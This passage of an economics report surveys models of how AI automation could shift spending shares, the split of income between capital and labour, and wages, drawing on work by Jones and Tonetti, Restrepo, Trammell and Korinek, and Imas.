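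In all of these models, whatever AI makes easier to produce gets cheaper relative to other things, and people use relatively more of it. That holds for any elasticity of substitution (σ) above zero, as long as tastes don't turn sharply against the product. The models differ in their predictions of how much people will spend on the product and how many will work in producing it.

The firmest forecast about spending is that the share going to food, clothing and other nondurable goods will keep falling. In both of Foerster and colleagues' forecasts, the whole range for the change in that share is below zero, and any extra income from AI would also push the share down.

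The outlook for software and professional services is much less certain. If AI made that sector ten times as productive relative to the others, its share would fall from 12.7% to about 4% at σ = 0.5, and rise to about 32% at σ = 1.5. New uses could also reverse the fall. The historical estimates don't rule out either value of σ for this sector, but good advice to an investor or a student choosing a career would depend heavily on which is right.

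Whether health care and education grow or shrink as a share of spending depends mainly on how much of the work AI can do. If it handles the paperwork but not the care or teaching, their share will probably rise. If it also makes care and teaching much cheaper, their share could fall, although people might value attention from a human enough to keep paying for it.

An industry with slow productivity growth can also shrink as a share of the economy. Construction's productivity growth was high in the early post-war years, then fell and never fully recovered, yet the industry's share of GDP fell from 4.1% to 3.6%. The Baumol effect enlarges an industry only if customers keep buying as its prices rise, and customers can respond to higher construction prices by buying fewer new buildings.

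## How income would divide between workers and machines

When tasks are complements, the share of national income that goes to machines' owners can fall because the tasks machines already do become cheaper, just as a fast-improving industry's share of spending falls. But machines also take over new tasks, and the money once paid in wages for those tasks then goes to the machines' owners.

### Two forces on capital's share

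Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, build a growth model from these two kinds of progress. In an earlier draft, Jones and Liu call the result a "tug of war". A simple version of the task model shows how it works. If machines are equally good at all their tasks, and people at all of theirs, then

capital share ÷ labour share = (b/(1−b))^(1/σ) × M^((σ−1)/σ)

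- b is the share of tasks that machines do.
- M is machine capacity per worker, meaning the number of machines per worker times how much each can do compared with a person.

Suppose σ = 0.5, machines do half of all tasks, and M is 2. The formula gives a ratio of 1 to 2, so capital receives a third of income. If the machines become twice as good, the ratio falls to 1 to 4 and capital's share falls to 20%. For capital's share to return to a third, machines would have to do 59% of tasks. In general, the split stays constant if b/(1−b) grows at 1−σ times the growth rate of M.

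US history fits this account. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, machines' share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 72% in 2000, but capital's share of income slipped from 35% to 33%. By 2023 machines did 81% of tasks and capital received 42% of income. The task shares are ChatGPT's estimates, while the income shares come from official data. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if new automation had stopped in 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. They also calculate that if it had stopped in carmaking in 1987, capital's share of that industry's income in 2017 would have been 16% instead of 52%.

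The two pairs of economists disagree about how much machines have improved. According to Jones and Tonetti, Jones and Liu found that the average productivity of machines at given tasks in manufacturing had hardly grown since 1960. Jones and Tonetti find rapid improvement in every industry they study. The results differ partly because Jones and Liu assume people's productivity at each task never changes and infer automation from industry data, without a separate list of automated tasks. The tug of war can occur whether or not machines improve, because M also rises when firms buy more of them.

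### Three endings for capital's share

Jones and Tonetti simulate how income would divide between workers and machines in the future, with σ = 0.3. The result depends on what happens to the last few tasks.

| Tasks in the long run | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|
| Machines do all of them | Rises to 100% |
| People always keep 3% | Falls to zero |
| People's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36–37% |

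In the middle row, workers end up with nearly all the income even though they do only 3% of the tasks. Machines become so productive at the other 97% that those tasks cost almost nothing, and spending goes to the work that is still scarce. Workers do well in this economy, although growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year.

The stable share in the last row comes from the curve that Jones and Tonetti use to rank tasks by how well they suit machines. In the long run, capital's share is 1/(μ × (1−σ)), where μ (mu) measures how steeply machines' advantage drops over the last tasks. With μ = 3.93, this gives 36%. (Their draft prints μ as 3.46, which would give 41%, but they seem to have swapped two parameters.) Capital received between 33% and 42% of income in the years used to fit the curve, which partly explains why the future share falls in the same range.

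The three simulations differ only in the last few percent of tasks, so in the slow case it will be decades before anyone can tell from growth which outcome to expect. Capital's share of income is no better as an early signal, because it depends on how fast machines are now taking over tasks relative to how fast they are improving. Its nine-point rise between 2000 and 2023 is compatible with all three outcomes.

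If automation ran out of tasks, capital's share of income could fall quickly. With σ = 0.3 and machine capacity per worker growing 5% a year, it would drop from 37% to 10% within about 14 years of an abrupt stop in automation.

### When computing power can do any job

These endings give shares of income but not what a worker would earn if machines could do everything. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works this out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute, which includes the energy and robots that physical work needs. The definition doesn't require automation to be cheap.

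Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep rising unless bottleneck work also expands or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, running deliveries and doing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

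If compute keeps growing, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, at least in part:

1. As compute expands, output of automated work rises. Any essential job that only people do becomes scarcer by comparison, so its price rises.
2. Once that price exceeds the cost of doing the job with compute, firms automate it.
3. When compute can expand every essential job, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves.

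Output is then proportional to compute plus the amount of compute that would be needed to replace the workforce. Supplementary work that only people still do adds a separate, limited amount.

For example, an economy might have 100 workers, each of whom can either design or build. Each unit of output takes one designer and one builder, so without computers the economy makes 50 units and the average wage is 0.5 units. If AGI can do a designer's work with 1 unit of compute and a builder's with 3, making a unit of output entirely by machine takes 4 units of compute, so each unit of compute is worth a quarter of a unit of output. People then earn the most as builders, because each builder saves 3 units of compute and so earns 0.75 units of output.

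Once compute exceeds 100 units, which is enough to design everything that 100 builders can build, output is (compute + 300)/4.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 300 | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 825 | 75 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 7,575 | 75 | 1% |

Wages end up 50% higher than before AGI and stay there while output keeps growing. In the last row, output would fall by only 0.5% if half the workers stopped working, compared with 50% without computers. The title of Restrepo's paper refers to this small loss.

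The limit on wages also applies to supplementary work. If replacing a judge took 5 units of compute, firms or courts could do it for 1.25 units of output. A judge who earned less than that would keep the job, but judges' pay couldn't stay above that amount for long.

### Why average wages don't fall in this model

Restrepo proves that total wages are never lower than they were before AGI. If they were, a group of workers could leave, produce as they used to without AI and earn their old income. In the example, a designer and a builder can always make one unit together, so the average wage can't fall below 0.5.

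The proof applies to workers as a group. Suppose 50 of the 100 workers can only design, the other 50 can only build, and each earned 0.5 before AGI. After AGI becomes widespread, each designer earns 0.25 and each builder 0.75. Total wages are still 50, but the designers' pay has halved.

The proof also compares AGI with an economy that has no automation. Suppose AI can design but cannot yet build, and compute is already plentiful, at 3,000 units. All 100 workers become builders, and the economy produces 100 units of output. Compute is in surplus and earns nothing, so each worker earns 1. Once AI can build as well, output rises from 100 to 825 but wages fall from 1 to 0.75, which is still more than workers earned before any automation.

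Restrepo describes an algorithm-binding transition, in which firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Some workers earn high pay because AI can't yet replace them, then lose it suddenly when AI becomes able to do their last remaining task. If compute is the scarce input instead, firms automate tasks gradually as compute becomes cheaper, so pay changes smoothly.

Scarce land would weaken the guarantee further. If the economy in the example had land for only 150 units of output, compute beyond 300 units would be useless and therefore free. Workers' labour would then save only free compute, so it would earn nothing and all income would go to landowners. The group that wanted to produce without AI would have to rent land at prices it couldn't afford. Restrepo replies that AI can help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it doesn't, wages and land income together would rise,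 though this helps only workers who own land.

### How soon compute could outweigh people

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't exceed workers' share of the total computing power of brains and machines. This limit barely constrains labour's share today, because machines have far less computing power than people do. If the combined capacity of Nvidia's chips keeps doubling every ten months, from the equivalent of 10 million brains in early 2026, it would match 8 billion people after about eight years. That assumes a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At 10^18, the top of Restrepo's range, it would take about 16 years. These estimates are rough, because the computing power needed to replace a worker may be very different from what a brain uses.

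Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, doubt that compute will keep growing so quickly. Much of the past growth came from falling chip prices. The price of a given level of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The graphics chips used for AI improved for longer, but face the same physical limits. If chips stop getting cheaper, spending will have to rise in proportion to compute. Firms might then keep employing people for a long time in jobs that AI can do, because people cost less.

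Thompson and colleagues also think Restrepo's definition of AGI is stricter than necessary. AI can't replace athletes, for example, because people watch sport for the human effort, but growth could still continue without limit if AI could do enough other work. The model's conclusions about growth therefore require less of AI than its definition of AGI does, but its cap on wages wouldn't apply to work that no amount of compute can replace.

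Their doubts about workers are more serious. They point out that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not help workers, even if full automation is better for them than none. This happened in the example when AI learned to build. They also note that Restrepo assumes workers receive the full value of what they add to output. If the owners of AI became wealthy enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules so that workers received less.

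### What automated science adds

Restrepo extends the model by letting compute do research too. Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, and output grows at the sum of the growth rates of technology and compute. With β = 3.1 and compute growing 10% a year, technology grows 3.2% a year and output 13.2%. Growth no longer depends on the number of human researchers, so it can continue even if the population shrinks.

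Economic growth does not explode in this version because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, instead of letting higher output and better research speed it up.

In the basic model wages stop rising, but when science is automated they keep growing. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and therefore also each worker who does work that compute would otherwise do. In the numerical case above, wages would grow 3.2% a year, faster than US incomes have grown over the past 150 years. Labour's share of income would still fall towards zero, because output would grow much faster than wages.

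Using the same numbers, Restrepo calculates that an economy should give about 21% of its compute to science in the long run. This assumes that people discount the future by 2% a year and value each doubling of consumption equally. The share should be higher during the transition, because discoveries benefit all later production.

### Why wages could rise or fall

The average wage is output per worker times the labour share. If AI raises output sharply while the labour share falls sharply, wages could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek show that which happens depends on how closely machines can replace people, what else is scarce and which technologies improve.

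If a robot and a worker are perfectly interchangeable, extra robots don't raise wages, but if people still do some things a little differently, wages can rise quickly, even if σ is well above 1. For example, with σ = 2, one unit of labour and one unit of machines, the task formula from the start of the report gives a wage of 2 and a labour share of 50%. With 10,000 units of machines, the wage is 101 and the labour share is 1%.

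Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investment has caught up. If their skills are different, total pay for existing workers must rise, although those who compete with them directly may earn less.

The comparison assumes that workers keep the equipment they need. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors can put capital either into robots that produce goods on their own or into equipment that people use. When robots improve, investors move capital to them, so workers have less equipment and earn less. If equipment receives a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, doubling the productivity of robots lowers wages by 29%. To keep wages from falling, the technology that helps workers would have to improve at least half as fast as robots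 do.

Scarce land also holds wages down, because workers have to share it with a growing number of machines. If only machines improve and land always receives 5% of income, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and machines is below 20. If land receives 20%, σ has to be below 5. Wages could therefore rise even if machines were very good substitutes for people, but not if they were perfect substitutes.

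Trammell and Korinek describe work by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise while automation is incomplete, then fall and stagnate once machines can do everything. They consider the initial rise a robust result, because early automation lets workers concentrate on the tasks that limit output. The later fall is less certain, because historical data on output and wages can't show how productive a person would be alongside machines that do all the same work. Assumptions that fit the past equally well therefore imply different wages after full automation.

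Averages also hide differences between jobs. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect on a job depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Accounting software did the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised, paid better and employed fewer people. Inventory systems did the harder parts of warehouse work, which opened the job to more people and lowered its pay. In studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, AI has so far narrowed gaps in performance among coders, customer service workers and writers, but widened them among debaters and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

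### Will people pay for human involvement?

Restrepo accounts for patients who prefer a human therapist by assuming that AI would need more compute to make up for the missing human touch. He suggests that with enough compute, patients would choose a tireless AI as skilled as the world's best experts. Imas, an economist who studies consumer preferences, thinks that in many jobs the human is part of what people are buying.

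Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people get richer and spend more of their income on such services. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall but doesn't expect it to approach zero. He limits this forecast to rich countries, because poorer ones often depend on selling the kinds of goods that AI would make cheap.

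His evidence comes from several sources:

- In a 2021 study, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributed over 75% of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices.
- The highest-earning fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.
- In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44%, but that of AI-made work by only 21%.
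- The services he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

The experiment shows that people value art more when a human made it, but patients may care less about who reads an X-ray. The 50 million jobs also include a lot of work that customers would happily leave to machines. Imas expects that once AI does the paperwork, the personal part of a job will become most of what customers pay for. The first item on the list is good evidence that richer societies buy different things, but not that they will keep buying more human labour.

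Philip Trammell disputes that last step. He and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued that labour's share would go to zero, as Albrecht (2026) recounts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls that argument "too quick", because some goods are "human-intrinsic". A concert with human performers, for example, needs human performers even if robots can play just as well. But he doesn't think that what today's rich buy shows what everyone will buy in a richer future.

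In comments below Imas's essay, Trammell points out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers. He thinks this is mainly because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Today's rich may likewise spend heavily on personal service only because nobody has yet invented products they would like better.

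Suppose people divide their spending equally among ten products, one of which is human service. If inventors add 90 machine-made products that are just as popular, human service falls from 10% of spending to 1%, even though people like it as much as before. If total spending also grows tenfold, the amount spent on human service stays the same. Trammell and Korinek give the real example of horses, which do far fewer jobs than they once did, though total spending on them has not approached zero.

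Imas replies that medieval lords had no cheap machine-made alternatives, while rich people today have them and still choose human service. He also thinks performers are too narrow an example, since education and care are much larger. Trammell concedes that if medicine and even coffee shops are partly relational, the relational share may have risen over time.

Trammell is right that comparing rich and poor households at one date can't show the effect of products that don't exist yet. But performers are a poor measure of everything people might want from one another. It would be more useful to know how much of what patients and parents pay for is human contact, and whether that share has grown as new products arrived, but neither economist has measured this.

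Evidence on the labour share so far partly supports each of them. Imas cites research by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer households buy more labour-intensive goods, but that changes in technology pushed the labour share down. In *Latent changes in the labour share*, Goos and van't Klooster (2026) find that shifts between US industries have had little overall effect on it because large shifts in demand cancelled out. They conclude that AI need not make the labour share fall forever, since these shifts might not cancel out in future.

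### Which assumptions produce which outcome

| Labour share in the long run | Main assumptions | Wages | Model or argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards zero | Compute can do all work at a fixed cost, and nothing else is scarce | Level off above the pre-AGI average | Restrepo, basic model |
| Towards zero | The same, and compute also does research | Keep rising | Restrepo, with science |
| Towards zero | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, and land matters little | Rise quickly | Trammell and Korinek |
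| Towards zero | Robots draw equipment or land away from workers | Can fall | Trammell and Korinek |
| Roughly constant | Automation keeps pace with better machines | Rise with output | Jones and Liu; Jones and Tonetti |
| Towards 100% | Some essential tasks always need people | Rise, eventually slowly | Jones and Tonetti |
| Lower but still substantial | Richer people keep wanting human involvement, despite new products | Depend on demand for it | Imas |

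The largest disagreement is over whether people will keep any essential work that machines can't do at any price. If they do, the scarcity of their labour raises their share of income; otherwise, their share shrinks as the number of machines grows. Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ), mostly below 1, can't settle this because they are based on machines that could do only some of the work.

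Growth can be fast without the labour share collapsing. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines build more machines without human labour, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people, and σ between the two is exactly 1. Consumption can then grow explosively while workers in the consumer goods industries keep a constant share of the income. They set this case aside because a slightly different σ would remove the result.

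Households can also earn income from machines they own, so the labour share alone doesn't determine what they live on. In the example with 3,000 units of compute, wages come to 75 and compute earns 750. If workers owned a tenth of the compute, their income would double. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing what it earns. Trammell and Patel argued for a global progressive tax on capital, which they considered almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.
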